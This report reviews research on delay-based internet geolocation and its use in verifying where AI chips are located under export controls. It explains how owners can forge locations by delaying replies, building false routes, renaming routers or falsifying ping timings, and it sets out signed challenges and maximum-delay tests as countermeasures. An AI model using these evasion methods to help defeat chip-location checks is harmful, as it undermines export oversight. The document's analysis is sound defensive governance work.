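| Owner knows the calibration, all moves | 17% |

When the owner knew the calibration, the forgeries were more accurate but the share that passed halved, because a better-informed owner adds more delay and so produces larger regions. An owner who can only add delay has to choose between getting close to the intended location and avoiding notice. This tradeoff is the study's most encouraging result for anyone who relies on CBG.

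Short moves largely avoid this trade-off because they need little extra delay. Gill and colleagues observed that such moves barely changed the overall spread of region sizes. The user therefore has a weak defence against an owner who needs to make a chip appear only a few hundred kilometres from its true location, for instance across a nearby border.

IAPS later relied on the 74% to judge how far a smuggler could shift a chip, but the figure is only the share of attempted moves under 1,000 km that left a region below the limit. It does not measure whether the target appeared where the owner wanted. On the overall trend, an attempted move of 500 km by an owner without the calibration adds about 350 km to the median forging error. Many of the attempts that passed had therefore probably moved the result only part of the way, and some will have passed because they moved it so little.

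The 74% pass rate is an average over all moves shorter than 1,000 km, not the rate for a move of 1,000 km. Because region size grows with the length of the move, the pass rate was presumably lower near 1,000 km and higher for a move of 100 km.

The 74% is also a success rate across attempts with different pairs of true and forged locations, so it does not imply an independent 26% chance of catching the owner at each inspection. The same pair will tend to give a similar region each time, so repeating the test might never catch some forgeries. An owner who knew the landmarks and could estimate the region in advance might also do better than 74% by choosing only locations that would pass.

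The figure also depends on the limit. In the 2004 tests by Gueye and colleagues, 80% of the regions for American hosts were smaller than about 100,000 square km, a tenth of the limit that Gill and colleagues used. A regulator could lower the limit to 100,000 square km to catch more of the short moves, but judging by the 2004 tests, this would also reject a fifth of honest results.

The main omission from this part of the study is the share of honest targets that passed the limit. Gill and colleagues plotted the sizes of the honest regions but did not report that share. Without it, the 74% figure does not show how well the alarm works. If 99% of honest targets passed, a failure would be good evidence of cheating. If only 75% did, the alarm would hardly distinguish a short lie from the truth. They justified discarding the large regions anyway, because a region of that size is useless whatever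 caused it. That reasoning suits a website, which can fall back on another check, better than it suits a regulator, who would have to tell the owner of an honest data centre that it had failed.

The table of forging results also contains a figure of 74%, but only by coincidence. It is the share of attempts that moved the target in a direction within 45 degrees of the intended one.

### False routes

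Route-aware methods locate the target from the last few routers on the path. Octant is one such method, and *Towards IP geolocation using delay and topology measurements* (Katz-Bassett, John and colleagues, 2006) introduced another. A link between neighbouring routers is usually much straighter than a whole path across the internet, so its delay indicates distance more accurately.

This extra information sometimes helps the user against an owner who can only delay replies. Suppose all the traffic to the target enters the owner's network through one router. The last stretch, from that router to the target, should take about the same time whichever landmark sent the message. If the owner delays replies to some landmarks more than others, this stretch appears to take a different time for each, which the user can notice. The user can also keep only the shortest time. The owner can then do no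 more than add the same delay for every landmark, which enlarges the region around the router without moving its centre.

The protection weakens when the network has several entrances, because the owner can then choose a different delay for each. Gill and colleagues argue that this is equivalent to misleading CBG when CBG has only one landmark per entrance. They reached these conclusions by analysis and did not test them.

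The cloud provider can do much more, because it controls how its internal network appears in the landmarks' measurements. Gill and colleagues argue that with three or more entrances, far enough apart, the provider could in theory make a target appear anywhere on Earth. In practice, the provider would need to know fairly well where the method places the entrance routers and how it converts delay to distance. A determined owner could learn both from the method's results for its other machines.

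The test used a simulator of a general route-aware method and an invented network with four entrances, in British Columbia, California, New York State and Florida. The 11 intended locations were spread across the United States, and all the landmarks were there too. The targets were the same 50 North American servers and another 30 in Europe. Pairing each target with each intended location gave 880 attempts.

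The test had two versions. In one, the method worked out the routers' positions from delays alone. In the other, the method, like Octant, also relied on the city names that many operators include in their routers' names, and the owner could make those names misleading.

| | Method uses delays and routes | Method also trusts router names |
|---|---|---|
| Median forging error, North American targets | 680 km | about 50 km |
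| Median forging error, European targets | 929 km | about 50 km |
| Median region when the target is honest | 102,273 square km | 4,448 square km |
| Median region when the routes are false | 50,441 square km | 790 square km |

Without router names, the median error for North American targets was almost the same as the 671 km that late answers achieved against CBG, but the other results were far worse for the user. All 330 attempts to make a European target appear to be in the United States succeeded, even though every landmark was there. Placing landmarks in the protected area works against late answers, but it failed here because the invented network also had entrances in that area. The error grew only slowly with the distance of the move, so a distant location was not much harder to forge than a near one.

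When the method trusted router names, half of the attempts to fake a location produced an estimate within 50 km of the intended false location. Octant's median error for honest servers was 35 to 40 km, so a method of this kind could place a server at a chosen false location nearly as accurately as at its true one. The median error varied by less than 60 km between moves of 500 km and moves of 4,000 km, so the distance of the move had little effect.

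Region size did not help detect false routes in either form of the test. The median region for a false route was about half the size of the median honest region. With router names, it was less than a fifth of the size, with the same area as a disk of 16 km radius. A user who took a small region as a sign of confidence would have trusted the forgeries more than the honest results.

Gill and colleagues also looked for signs of forgery in the shape of the route and found a partial one. They added up the distances between the estimated positions of successive routers and divided the total by the straight-line distance from the landmark to the target. If the route on the map is 3,000 km long and the target appears to be 1,000 km away, the ratio is 3. False routes tended to have higher ratios than real ones, so a user could ignore landmarks with very indirect routes or give them less weight. But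 honest routes are often indirect too, and Gill and colleagues did not propose a threshold or report how many forgeries one would catch. They also pointed out that an owner could make the false routes straighter by designing the false network more carefully. Their own false network was simple, so a skilled owner might forge locations with smaller errors than they measured.

These results come from a simulation and depend on the owner having a private network with entrances thousands of kilometres apart. A large cloud company has such a network and a state might, but a smuggler with one rack of servers and an ordinary internet connection does not. Gill and colleagues judged that misleading router names could work even for a network with a single entrance.

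### Why the more accurate method did worse

Gill and colleagues said their most surprising finding was that the method that was better at locating honest targets was also easier to fool. The same features explain both results.

CBG uses one delay measurement per landmark, and the target's owner can only increase it. A route-aware method also uses the routers on the path, the delay of each link, and sometimes the routers' names. When the owner is honest, this extra information narrows down the target's location. But the last routers before the target often belong to the same owner, and they have the most influence on where the method places the target.

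Octant uses routers as extra landmarks, which conflicts with the assumption that landmarks can be trusted. Gill and colleagues ruled out owners who break into landmarks, but in a route-aware method an owner can supply new landmarks without breaking into anything. These extra landmarks are also the closest to the target, so Octant gives their measurements more weight.

A router's name is even weaker evidence, because an operator can choose any name, whereas the speed of light limits how early a target can answer. Names can also be wrong when nobody is cheating. Wong and colleagues found some routers whose names indicated the wrong state, several hundred miles from their true location, because the operator had named them after the network at the other end of the link. Octant detected these errors by comparing the names with measured delays. That check works only if enough of the delays are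 measured from outside the owner's network.

Octant's minimum distances are also a weak point, because they remove the guarantee that a late answer never excludes the true location. In the example on a line, suppose the western landmark assumed that the target was at most 100 km closer than the maximum distance. A target that delayed its answer enough to raise the maximum to 750 km would also raise the minimum to 650 km. If the eastern landmark set only a maximum, the region would run from 650 to 750 km, exactly as it would for an honest machine at the 700 km mark, and the true location would lie outside it.

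*How to Catch when Proxies Lie* (Weinberg, Cho, Gill and colleagues, 2018) revisited the 2010 results and gave minimum distances as a particular reason why more elaborate methods are easier to mislead. In its own test on 190 computers belonging to volunteers and paid workers around the world, CBG's region contained the reported location for 90% of them. A version of Octant with minimum distances but without the route features missed it for about half. The test involved no deliberate deception, but most participants measured the delays with a web application under Windows, which added noise and some readings that were far too long. A reading that is too long increases the minimum distance, whether the extra delay is accidental or deliberate.

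## Unprotected timing measurements

Gill and colleagues based their 2010 analysis on the rule that an owner can lengthen an RTT but never shorten it. In 2017 Abdou and colleagues showed that this rule holds for the signal's actual travel time but not always for the RTT a landmark records. Delay-based methods commonly get their RTTs from the network diagnostic tools ping and traceroute. These tools do not protect the integrity of their timing, so the reported RTT may differ from the time the message actually took. A target can therefore make its delays look shorter as well as longer.

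The landmark calculates an RTT that is too short and draws a disk that is too small, even though no signal has travelled faster than light. To demonstrate this, Abdou and colleagues set up a public machine that anyone could ping. The measured RTT was correct for the first five messages, then fell by 2 ms with each of the next 25. The total reduction of 50 ms is enough to shrink the radius of a disk drawn at the fibre speed limit by 5,000 km.

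INCIBE's *CVE-2025-47268* (2025), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes another flaw, in a widely used Linux version of ping. Until a fix in June 2025, a specially made reply could make that version collect incorrect data.

### What a shortened delay changes

In the earlier example, the goal is to make a target at the 300 km mark of a 1,000 km line between two landmarks appear at the 700 km mark. Added delay can extend the western disk far enough, but the eastern disk keeps its radius of 750 km, so CBG misses the intended location by 200 km.

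If the target can also make its delay to the eastern landmark look shorter, it can shrink that disk to 350 km. The region then runs from 650 to 750 km, centered exactly at 700 km. It is no wider than a region from honest measurements but excludes the true location, which the target could never achieve by only adding delay.

A target can misjudge the calibration and still appear close to its intended location. Suppose the calibration for both landmarks is 80 km per millisecond of RTT, but the target assumes 100 km. It changes each delay by 4 ms, which moves the edge of each disk by 320 km instead of the intended 400 km. The region then runs from 570 to 670 km, and CBG's estimate is 80 km from the intended location. When the target could only add delay, the same mistake produced an error of 240 km and a region 420 km long. Here the region is still 100 km long, so its size does not reveal the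 forgery.

### The 2017 test

Abdou and colleagues measured the effect using real delays between 144 PlanetLab servers, and altered those delays mathematically to simulate dishonest targets. The servers included 122 landmarks and 51 targets, with 29 servers in both roles. The researchers simulated each target pretending to be in each of 50 places, for 2,550 attempts in all. *Internet Location Verification* (Abdou, 2015), a doctoral thesis that reports the same experiment, dates the delays to 27 March 2014 and describes the places as the centres of 20 countries and 30 American states. Half of the attempted moves were longer than about 7,600 km, roughly the distance from London to Denver.

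They ran every attempt against CBG, GeoPing and SegPoly. GeoPing is the older method that compares patterns of delays. SegPoly, short for "segmented polynomial", sorts a landmark's calibration measurements into groups and fits a separate curve to each group. Like CBG, it then looks for the area where the landmarks' distance limits overlap.

The four modelled targets all knew where the landmarks were, but none knew the calibration. The first matched the 2010 study's less informed owner, which could only add delay and assumed that signals travel at the fibre speed limit. The second could also only add delay but assumed half that speed, because earlier measurements by Katz-Bassett and colleagues suggested that real internet traffic covers distance at about that rate. The third also assumed half the limit but could either increase or decrease delays. The fourth could also change delays in both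 directions, and it knew its own true RTT to every landmark.

| Modelled target | Median forging error, CBG | Median region, CBG | Median forging error, GeoPing | Median forging error, SegPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds delay only, assumes the fibre speed limit | 6,300 km | 4.1 million square km | 6,700 km | 5,350 km |
| Adds delay only, assumes half that speed | 3,800 km | 17.3 million square km | 3,100 km | 3,600 km |
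| Changes delay both ways, assumes half that speed | 1,100 km | about 0.2 million square km | 1,800 km | 2,250 km |
| Changes delay both ways, knows its true RTTs | 700 km | about 0.1 million square km | 1,630 km | 2,200 km |

Abdou and colleagues' summary table lists the median CBG region in the third row as 2 million square km. This is probably a misprint for 0.2 million, because they also report that 71% of that target's regions were no larger than 2 million square km. Abdou puts half of the regions below 0.2 million, about the area of Great Britain.

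The targets in the second and third rows differ only in the ability to shorten delays, which reduced the median error against CBG by 71%. The first and second rows differ only in the assumption about speed, and the more realistic assumption reduced the error by 40% without any shortening. Abdou and colleagues described their errors as less than a fifth of those in earlier work, but that figure compares the first row with the third and so combines the two effects.

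With the better assumption about speed, the median region for the target that could only add delay grew from 4.1 million to 17.3 million square km, slightly more than the area of Russia. Gill and colleagues had found the same trade-off, in which a more accurate forgery is easier to notice. Targets that could shorten delays avoided this trade-off. The fourth target was more accurate than the third and also produced smaller regions.

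Knowing its own RTTs reduced the fourth target's error by 36% against CBG but by only 9% against GeoPing and 2% against SegPoly. Abdou and colleagues therefore suggest that CBG landmarks should ideally answer timing messages only from one another. That would make forgery harder, but the third target's median error would still be 1,100 km.

### How precise the forgeries were

The 2017 paper's abstract reports that targets misrepresented their location by over 15,000 km, and that some forgeries came within 100 km of the intended place. One target did both in an attempt against CBG, trying to move 15,092 km and missing by 71 km. But only a little over 50 of the 2,550 attempts against CBG, or about 2%, had errors below 100 km. A third of the errors were below 700 km and two-thirds were below 1,700 km. All of these figures are for the third target, which Abdou and colleagues considered the most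 realistic.

Some of the remaining error comes from the methods themselves. Even if a target perfectly imitated a distant machine's delays, CBG would place the target where it would have placed that machine, which might be far from the machine's true position.

Whether an error of 1,700 km matters depends on the size of the country. Abdou and colleagues reasoned that at least two-thirds of foreign users could pass a check for being in the United States, because 1,700 km is less than half the country's width. They inferred this from the size of the errors and did not count how many forged positions fell inside the border. But the country is much shorter from north to south. Canada begins only about 1,000 km north of the centre of the contiguous states, so an error of 1,700 km in that direction would put the target well inside Canada.

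They also estimated that about 88% of European targets could appear to be in the contiguous United States, which spans about 49 degrees as seen from the western edge of Europe. They based this on the 88% of attempts in which the direction of the move was wrong by less than 50 degrees. But an error of up to 50 degrees to either side covers an arc about twice as wide as the country. Abdou answers that a target could aim at one edge of the country and, if that failed, at the other, so the estimate assumes that the target gets a second try. Many targets would not need one, since the median direction error was 9.5 degrees.

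Faking a location inside a smaller country is harder. In a round country 700 km across, a forged location aimed at the centre must land within 350 km of it, and fewer than a third of the attempts did. The results suggest that an attacker can control which large country or part of a continent a target appears to be in, and can occasionally place it within a much smaller area.

### Region size as an alarm

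In 2010, Gill and colleagues proposed rejecting any result with an unusually large region, but did not report how many honest targets this would reject. Abdou and colleagues measured this by running CBG on the unaltered delays of their 51 targets and comparing the regions with those from the third target's forgeries. A limit of 2 million square km, the area of a disk with a radius of about 800 km, rejected 8% of the honest targets and accepted 71% of the dishonest attempts.

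Such an alarm would be of little use to a regulator. If 20 of 1,000 inspected data centres were dishonest and these rates applied, the alarm would go off at about 78 honest sites and 6 dishonest ones, and would miss the other 14.

The 8% is also uncertain because it represents four computers out of 51 honest targets. The true rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 19%. The 2,550 attempts behind the 71% involved only 51 computers and 50 places, so they were far from independent.

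No other reported limit does much better. *On the Evasion of Delay-Based IP Geolocation*, an earlier technical report by Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot (2014), reports that a limit of 3.5 million square km rejected none of the honest targets and passed 75% of the forgeries. Even a much lower limit would not stop most of the forgeries without rejecting more honest targets, since half of the third target's regions were smaller than 0.2 million square km.

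A large region was a better sign of manipulation when targets could only add delay. The region exceeded 2 million square km in 58% of attempts by the first target, compared with 29% for the third. This advantage depends on the geolocation method. With SegPoly, the median region was below 1 million square km for all four targets, so region size was a weak sign of manipulation even when a target could only add delay. Abdou and colleagues attribute this to the way SegPoly fits its curves.

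### Comparison with the 2010 study

Abdou and colleagues tested late answers by copying the approach of the owner in the 2010 study who assumed the fibre speed limit. Their median forging error was more than five times as large as the 2010 study's, mainly because they tried to shift their targets' apparent locations much further.

| | 2010 study, within North America | 2017 study |
|---|---|---|
| Landmarks for each attempt | 49, all in North America | up to 122, around the world |
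| Attempts | 2,000 | 2,550 |
| Median attempted move | 1,379 km | about 7,600 km |
| Median error, added delay, fibre speed assumed | 1,143 km (83% of the median move) | 6,300 km (83%) |
| Median error, added delay, better-informed target | 671 km (49%) | 3,800 km (50%) |
| Median error, delay changed both ways | not tested | 1,100 km (14%) or 700 km (9%) |

As a share of the median move, the errors from added delay are almost identical in the two tests. Part of this may be luck, because different sets of landmarks would not usually give such a close match and a ratio of two medians is a rough measure. Even so, the match suggests that the later test reproduced the earlier result over longer distances.

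In the table's better-informed cases, the target's owner knew each landmark's calibration in 2010 but only assumed a more realistic speed in 2017. The error was about the same share of the move in both cases, so keeping the calibration secret may protect a landmark operator less than the 2010 results suggested.

Abdou and colleagues compared the studies more directly in the 2014 report, using the 2,002 attempts that fell within the range of distances tested in 2010. For moves of up to 5,000 km, 80% of the errors for their third target were below 900 km, compared with 2,266 km in the 2010 study. For moves of 5,000 to 11,000 km, three-quarters of the errors for that target were below 2,000 km, whereas three-quarters of the 2010 errors were above 6,120 km.

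The second comparison exaggerates the effect of shortened delays. Moves to other continents failed in 2010 partly because all the landmarks were in North America. The 2014 report also read the older figures off published graphs, and its target assumed a different signal speed. The comparison within the 2017 data, 3,800 km against 1,100 km, avoids all three problems.

Distance had been one of the user's main protections in 2010, but it also mattered less once a target could shorten delays. Against CBG, the correlation between the forging error and the distance of the attempted move was 0.89 for the first target, 0.54 for the third and 0.33 for the fourth, where 1 would mean that the error rose in exact proportion to the distance.

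Abdou and colleagues presented their results as contradicting the 2010 conclusion that a target could not control which country it appeared to be in. For targets that can only answer late, though, their data are mostly consistent with the earlier study. The two studies differ on whether targets are limited to late answers, which depends on how the landmarks take their measurements.

### Protecting the measurement

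To calculate an RTT correctly, the landmark needs a reliable send time and arrival time. Abdou and colleagues propose that it keep its own record of the send time. If storing every send time is inconvenient, the landmark can attach a cryptographic code that only it can produce, and check the code when the reply arrives.

The landmark should also put unpredictable content, such as a long random number, into each message and accept only a reply that depends on it. Nobody can then produce a correct reply before receiving the message. Sending messages at irregular intervals would be easier, but Abdou and colleagues judged that it would make forgeries less accurate without preventing them.

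These changes are all to the landmarks' software, and none is technically difficult. But Abdou and colleagues expected resistance to changing ping and traceroute, because the tools' ordinary uses don't require the extra work. A regulator could avoid this resistance by writing its own measurement software.

Random content prevents forged replies only if nobody between the landmark and the target can answer in the target's place. Weinberg and colleagues faced this problem when locating commercial proxies, which relay traffic between a user and other computers. They timed ordinary internet connections, which have some protection against forged replies. But a proxy sees each message, including any random number in it, so it can answer before the message reaches its destination.

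The reply should therefore also depend on a secret. *VerLoc* (2021) uses this method to let computers in a decentralised network check one another's locations. Two computers first agree on a secret. One then sends a random number, and the other returns a hash, a short code calculated from the secret and the number. A machine between them can read the number but cannot calculate the hash, so it cannot make the distance look shorter, although it can still delay messages to make the distance look longer.

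AI chips are also vulnerable to machines in the middle, because the owner usually controls the server and the network around the chip. If the chip only had to return a random number sent by the landmark, the owner could have a machine closer to the landmark return it instead. Requiring the number to be signed with a key that exists only inside the chip forces the message to travel all the way to the chip.

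### What a signed challenge removes

Abdou and colleagues did not repeat their test with protected timing, so its effect on the four modelled targets can only be inferred. If the landmark uses its own clock for both times, sends a fresh random number, and accepts only a signature from a key that cannot leave the chip, the recorded RTT cannot be shorter than the real one. The two targets that relied on shortened delays would then lose their advantage.

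The two targets that only added delay would do just as well, because the chip can sign promptly while its owner holds the reply for as long as necessary. In the conditions of the 2017 test, the lowest median error against CBG would therefore rise from 700 km to 3,800 km, but the owner could still move the estimate. The 2010 figures are a better guide for shorter moves. Under those conditions, a well-informed owner could still cut the error to about half the attempted distance.

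Abdou and colleagues reached a similar view in their 2014 report, noting that a random number does not stop a target from answering late. Abdou later wrote that the remedies would prevent the evasion analysed in the thesis. This claim is too broad, because two of the four modelled targets never shortened a delay.

A signature also does not make a long RTT more informative. As *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* points out, a long RTT does not show that a chip is outside a forbidden region, because the host machine can add delay.

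A landmark can still make a disk too small by subtracting too much time for signing when it converts delay into distance. *VerLoc* recommends a similar allowance for the time needed to calculate a hash. If the landmark subtracts 2 ms and the chip signs in 0.5 ms, the radius is 150 km too short at the fibre speed limit. Subtracting only the shortest time in which any such chip could sign avoids this error, but makes the disk larger for slower chips.

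Calibration creates a larger gap. Weinberg and colleagues report one landmark whose calibrated best line corresponded to 93.5 km per millisecond, less than half the fibre speed limit. A chip 1,000 km away on a direct fibre route could return a valid signature after little more than 10 ms, and that line would place it within about 500 km of the landmark. The resulting disk would exclude the chip's true location even though the signature and timing were correct.

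## Testing a claimed location instead of estimating one

The forgeries in the 2010 and 2017 tests worked because each method had to return a point, and an owner who controls the delays can move that point. A regulator rarely needs a point, because export licences name countries. It can instead ask whether a chip is inside a permitted area, A, or outside a forbidden area, B. IAPS similarly distinguishes the general problem of finding a chip that could be anywhere from the anti-smuggling problem of showing that a chip is not in a restricted country. It expects simpler methods to be enough for the anti-smuggling problem.

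### One-sided evidence

The regulator can answer both questions from the feasible region. The chip is inside A if the whole region lies in A, and outside B if no part of the region lies in B. If the region crosses the border in question, that test is inconclusive. In the Paris example, the region ruled out China but could not confirm France.

Only short delays make the region small enough to be useful. An RTT of 2 ms to a landmark in Amsterdam puts the chip within 200 km of Amsterdam. No delay can show that a chip is far from a landmark, because a nearby chip can also respond slowly. A chip with an RTT of 100 ms to a landmark in Beijing could still be close to Beijing. To establish that a chip is outside China, the regulator therefore needs it to respond quickly to a landmark in another country.

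Delaying answers helps a dishonest owner much less under such a test, because added delay never removes the true location from the region. The Canadian computers that appeared to be in the United States in the 2010 study would have failed a test that required the whole region to lie inside the United States, provided the regions computed without added delay included their true locations.

This protection disappears if the user accepts every claim that the measurements fail to refute. *ICLab* (2019) describes a platform that monitors internet censorship by running tests through VPN servers. These servers relay customers' traffic, and VPN companies advertise them as being in particular countries. The platform discards a server if any message would have had to travel faster than 153 km per millisecond to reach the advertised country and return in the measured time. Servers passed this check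 in only 55 of the 216 advertised countries, and passing means only that the measurements did not refute the claim. A server that waited an extra 300 ms before every answer would pass for any country.

ICLab could tolerate this gap because VPN companies had little reason to delay answers. A regulator cannot tolerate it and has to reject a chip unless the measurements prove that it is where it should be. *Geolocation of Data in the Cloud* (Gondree and Peterson, 2013) considers how a customer could check where a cloud provider keeps its data. According to IAPS, the paper did not treat added delay as a threat because its check required only that the claimed location fall within the region, whatever else the region included. Added delay cannot make such a check fail, but a provider could use it to get a false claim accepted.

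A single landmark can be enough to refute a claimed location, which is useful even when the target has no reason to delay its replies. Ye and colleagues checked the positions that two commercial databases, MaxMind and IPinfo, listed for 113,655 internet addresses. For each address, they took the landmark with the shortest RTT and tested whether the listed position was too far away for a signal in fibre to make the round trip in that time, after allowing for uncertainty in the positions. At least one database listed an impossible position for 6,852 addresses, or 6%. The true number of errors must be higher, because the test misses wrong positions that are close enough to the landmark to be possible. Ye and colleagues concluded that their system was more useful for refuting locations than for finding them.

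### Four premises

A short RTT proves that a chip is nearby only if four things are true:

1. Nobody could have prepared the reply before the challenge arrived.
2. The intended device produced the reply.
3. No signal travelled faster than the assumed speed, *v*.
4. The landmark is where its operator says it is and reports the RTT honestly.

If so, the device was within *v* × RTT / 2 of the landmark when it replied. This holds despite congestion, detours or an uncooperative owner, because these can only lengthen the RTT, which makes the conclusion weaker but not false. The conclusion covers only the moment of the reply, so a regulator who wants to know where the chip is next month has to repeat the test then.

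If the owner can predict the challenge, the chip can reply before the challenge arrives. A reply sent 3 ms early takes 300 km off the radius at the fibre speed limit, and with a longer head start the chip could be anywhere. Using a long random number as the challenge prevents this, because the chance of guessing 128 random bits is one in 2^128.

If a different device produced the reply, the calculation locates that device and provides no information about the chip. A signature rules this out only while the key stays in the chip, and Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might extract the key.

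A landmark's recorded position can be wrong by accident. If the error is at most 50 km, adding 50 km to the disk's radius keeps the true location inside the disk. Ye and colleagues added between 50 and 300 km, depending on how precisely they knew each landmark's position. They also discarded an address if a gap of more than 50 km separated the disk around its nearest landmark from another landmark's disk. Such a gap can mean that a landmark is misplaced or that several machines share the address. When Ye and colleagues raised the allowance to 250 km for every landmark, 85% of their refutations of MaxMind and 94% of those of IPinfo remained, so most did not depend on small errors in landmark positions. No fixed allowance covers a landmark that deliberately reports a false RTT, so guarding against that requires a different kind of protocol.

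### Choosing the speed

The radius is proportional to the speed chosen in the third premise. Calibrated speeds often fall between two-ninths and four-ninths of the speed of light in a vacuum. The alternatives are the speed limit in fibre, which is two-thirds of the vacuum speed, and the vacuum speed itself.

The table applies these speeds to an RTT of 10 ms and to two measured RTTs from *D-GATE* (2023), which proposes a system for controlling where and when people can use data. Its field test timed messages from a cloud data centre in Paris to others in Madrid, 1,052 km away, and Northern Virginia, about 6,338 km away.

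| Assumed speed | km per ms | Radius for 10 ms | Radius for Madrid's 18.5 ms | Radius for Virginia's 76.6 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-ninths of light speed | 67 | 330 km | 620 km (too small) | 2,550 km (too small) |
| Four-ninths of light speed | 133 | 670 km | 1,230 km | 5,100 km (too small) |
| ICLab's limit | 153 | 765 km | 1,415 km | 5,860 km (too small) |
| Fibre speed limit | 200 | 1,000 km | 1,850 km | 7,660 km |
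| Speed of light in a vacuum | 300 | 1,500 km | 2,775 km | 11,490 km |

The messages to Virginia averaged about 165 km per millisecond, which is faster than the first three speeds in the table. A disk drawn at any of those three speeds would have excluded the data centre's true location, even though nobody was trying to beat a limit.

Calibrated speeds are low because ordinary internet paths are slow. *Towards a Speed of Light Internet* (2015) found a median ping speed close to a quarter of the speed of light. A rule based on that speed would draw half of its disks too small, because half of all pings are faster. Speeds also vary widely. *Scale-free behavior of the Internet global performance* plotted the smallest RTTs between 2,114 pairs of computers in February 2002 and found very different values for pairs the same distance apart.

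A fitted speed therefore describes one set of measurements and goes out of date as networks improve. *Round Trip Time (RTT) Delay in the Internet* (2023) reports, for example, that routers that process packets in software could add hundreds or thousands of microseconds, and that better equipment has greatly reduced this delay.

An owner could lease a faster private connection rather than wait for the public internet to improve. Gondree and Peterson state that all delay-based geolocation, including their own, has to assume that the sites are not connected by a private network much better than the internet. In a passage that IAPS quotes, they concede that a provider who rents dark fibre may break this assumption. Dark fibre is cable that a customer can lease for its own traffic, which then avoids the congestion and many of the detours of the public internet. IAPS found that most of the literature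 makes the same assumption without stating it, and that nobody had calculated how much a private link could change the result.

Calibrating on public paths cannot remove this weakness, because the landmarks never time the private path. A calibrated rule that works very well on millions of ordinary connections can still fail for a chip whose owner has a better connection. The fibre speed limit still holds on a private cable, provided the signal stays in ordinary fibre.

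A low assumed speed, such as 153 km per millisecond, shrinks the disk, which can make a test either stricter or more lenient. ICLab discards a server when the disk misses the advertised country, so a disk that is too small makes it discard some honest servers. *ICLab* accepts this error to avoid attributing censorship to the wrong country. If a regulator instead passes a chip when the disk misses the forbidden country, a disk that is too small lets some smuggled chips pass.

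Signals can travel faster than the fibre speed limit if part of the route is through air or space. A straight link that is half fibre and half radio averages about 240 km per millisecond, so a disk drawn at the fibre speed limit would have a radius a sixth too small. IAPS expects such links to be difficult to build, partly because converting the signal between fibre and radio takes time.

Using the vacuum speed of light removes the problem, since no technology can exceed it, but it makes every radius 50% longer and every disk's area 2.25 times as large. IAPS ran some experiments with real ping times, which it does not describe in detail, and estimated that honest chips would often fail a test that assumes this speed, perhaps more than half the time. It therefore bases its proposal on the fibre speed limit and keeps the vacuum speed as a fallback in case fast private links become a serious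 concern.

### A maximum delay

The argument leads to a simple rule. Let *D* be the distance from the landmark to the nearest point of the forbidden area. A chip is outside that area if

RTT < 2*D* / *v*

The regulator can calculate this maximum in advance and reject any chip that never answers within it. IAPS proposes such a limit to counter deliberate delay. A smuggled chip that is too far away fails even if it answers promptly, so its owner gains nothing by adding delay.

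Suppose a landmark is 300 km from the border of a forbidden country. For each assumed speed, the next table gives the maximum RTT and the greatest distance from which a chip could answer in time over three kinds of connection. The ordinary connection runs at a quarter of the speed of light, the median ping speed from 2015. The distances assume that the chip signs instantly.

| Assumed speed | Maximum RTT | Ordinary connection | Straight private fibre | Straight radio link |
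|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-ninths of light speed | 9 ms | 340 km | 900 km | 1,350 km |
| Four-ninths of light speed | 4.5 ms | 170 km | 450 km | 675 km |
| Fibre speed limit | 3 ms | 110 km | 300 km | 450 km |
| Speed of light in a vacuum | 2 ms | 75 km | 200 km | 300 km |

Any distance above 300 km means a chip across the border could pass. If the test assumes four-ninths of the speed of light, a chip 150 km inside the forbidden country could pass over straight fibre. Using the fibre speed limit prevents this, but a chip 150 km inside could still pass over a straight radio link. If the test uses the vacuum speed, no chip across the border can pass, but an honest chip with an ordinary connection passes only within 75 km of the landmark.

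Raising the maximum delay to help honest owners also makes false acceptance more likely. An honest chip 150 km from the landmark, on an ordinary connection, needs 4 ms and fails if the maximum assumes that signals travel at full fibre speed. If the regulator allows 4 ms, this chip passes, but so could one 100 km across the border with a straight fibre link. Signing time makes the problem worse, because if signing takes 1 ms, a 3 ms maximum leaves only 2 ms for the messages to travel.

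Repeating the test reduces false rejections without this drawback, because one fast enough answer proves the claim, however many slow ones came before it. If congestion makes four out of five answers too slow, and each attempt is independent, a correctly located chip has a 99% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. If the premises hold, a chip across the border cannot pass however many attempts it makes. Repetition does not help a correctly located chip whose route always takes a long detour. That chip needs a closer landmark or a better connection.

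*AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, an online post, uses the speed of light in a vacuum to set the maximum round-trip time and a much lower speed to predict the times of honest chips. For a border 900 km away, the maximum is 6 ms. If real connections take 0.03 ms per kilometre of the round trip, a chip can meet that limit only when the landmark is within 100 km. The post measures the 900 km from the chip, but it is safer to measure from the landmark, which is the centre of the disk of possible locations. If the landmark is 100 km closer to the border than the chip is, the maximum has to fall to 5.3 ms.

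Close to a border, the rule allows only a very short delay. IAPS gives the example of Gdansk in Poland, about 100 km from Kaliningrad in Russia. To rule out a chip in Kaliningrad, a landmark in Gdansk could allow at most 1 ms at the fibre speed limit, or 0.67 ms at the vacuum speed. *D-GATE* measured 0.668 ms between two neighbouring data centres in Paris. With similar equipment in Gdansk, even a chip in a data centre next to the landmark would be close to failing the vacuum-speed test.

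Several landmarks together can sometimes rule out a country that none of them could rule out alone. In the Paris example, each of the three disks includes part of Germany, but their overlap includes none of it. If Germany were forbidden, a regulator who only compared each RTT with its own maximum would have rejected that target. Checking the overlap would have cleared it, at the same assumed speed and with no extra risk.

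### A worldwide test on commercial proxies

In a worldwide field test in 2018, Weinberg and colleagues checked the claimed locations of 2,269 VPN servers, which are a kind of proxy. The seven companies that operated the servers advertised locations in 222 countries and territories, and one company's list included North Korea and Pitcairn Island. The companies gave no proof, and they would have saved money by concentrating their servers in a few countries with cheap, reliable hosting.

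About 90% of the servers did not respond to pings, so Weinberg and colleagues timed ordinary connections through them from a computer in Frankfurt. Each measurement included the round trip between Frankfurt and the server, which they had to subtract. They estimated it by having the Frankfurt computer connect to itself through the server, which takes about two such round trips. If a landmark took 60 ms to reach through the server and the loop back to Frankfurt took 80 ms, they subtracted 49% of 80 ms, or about 39 ms, and attributed the remaining 21 ms to the round trip between the server and the landmark.

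This subtraction weakens the one-sided argument. If congestion adds 4 ms to the loop alone, the calculated RTT to the landmark is about 2 ms too short, so the disk may be too small. Weinberg and colleagues planned to measure such errors by setting up their own servers in known places.

The landmarks came from RIPE Atlas. Measurements from three landmarks on each continent first gave a server's rough location, and measurements from 25 others, chosen at random on the likely continent, then narrowed it down. This saved time because distant landmarks contribute little. In a separate check with all 250 of the network's main landmarks, most of the disks were so large that removing them did not change the final region.

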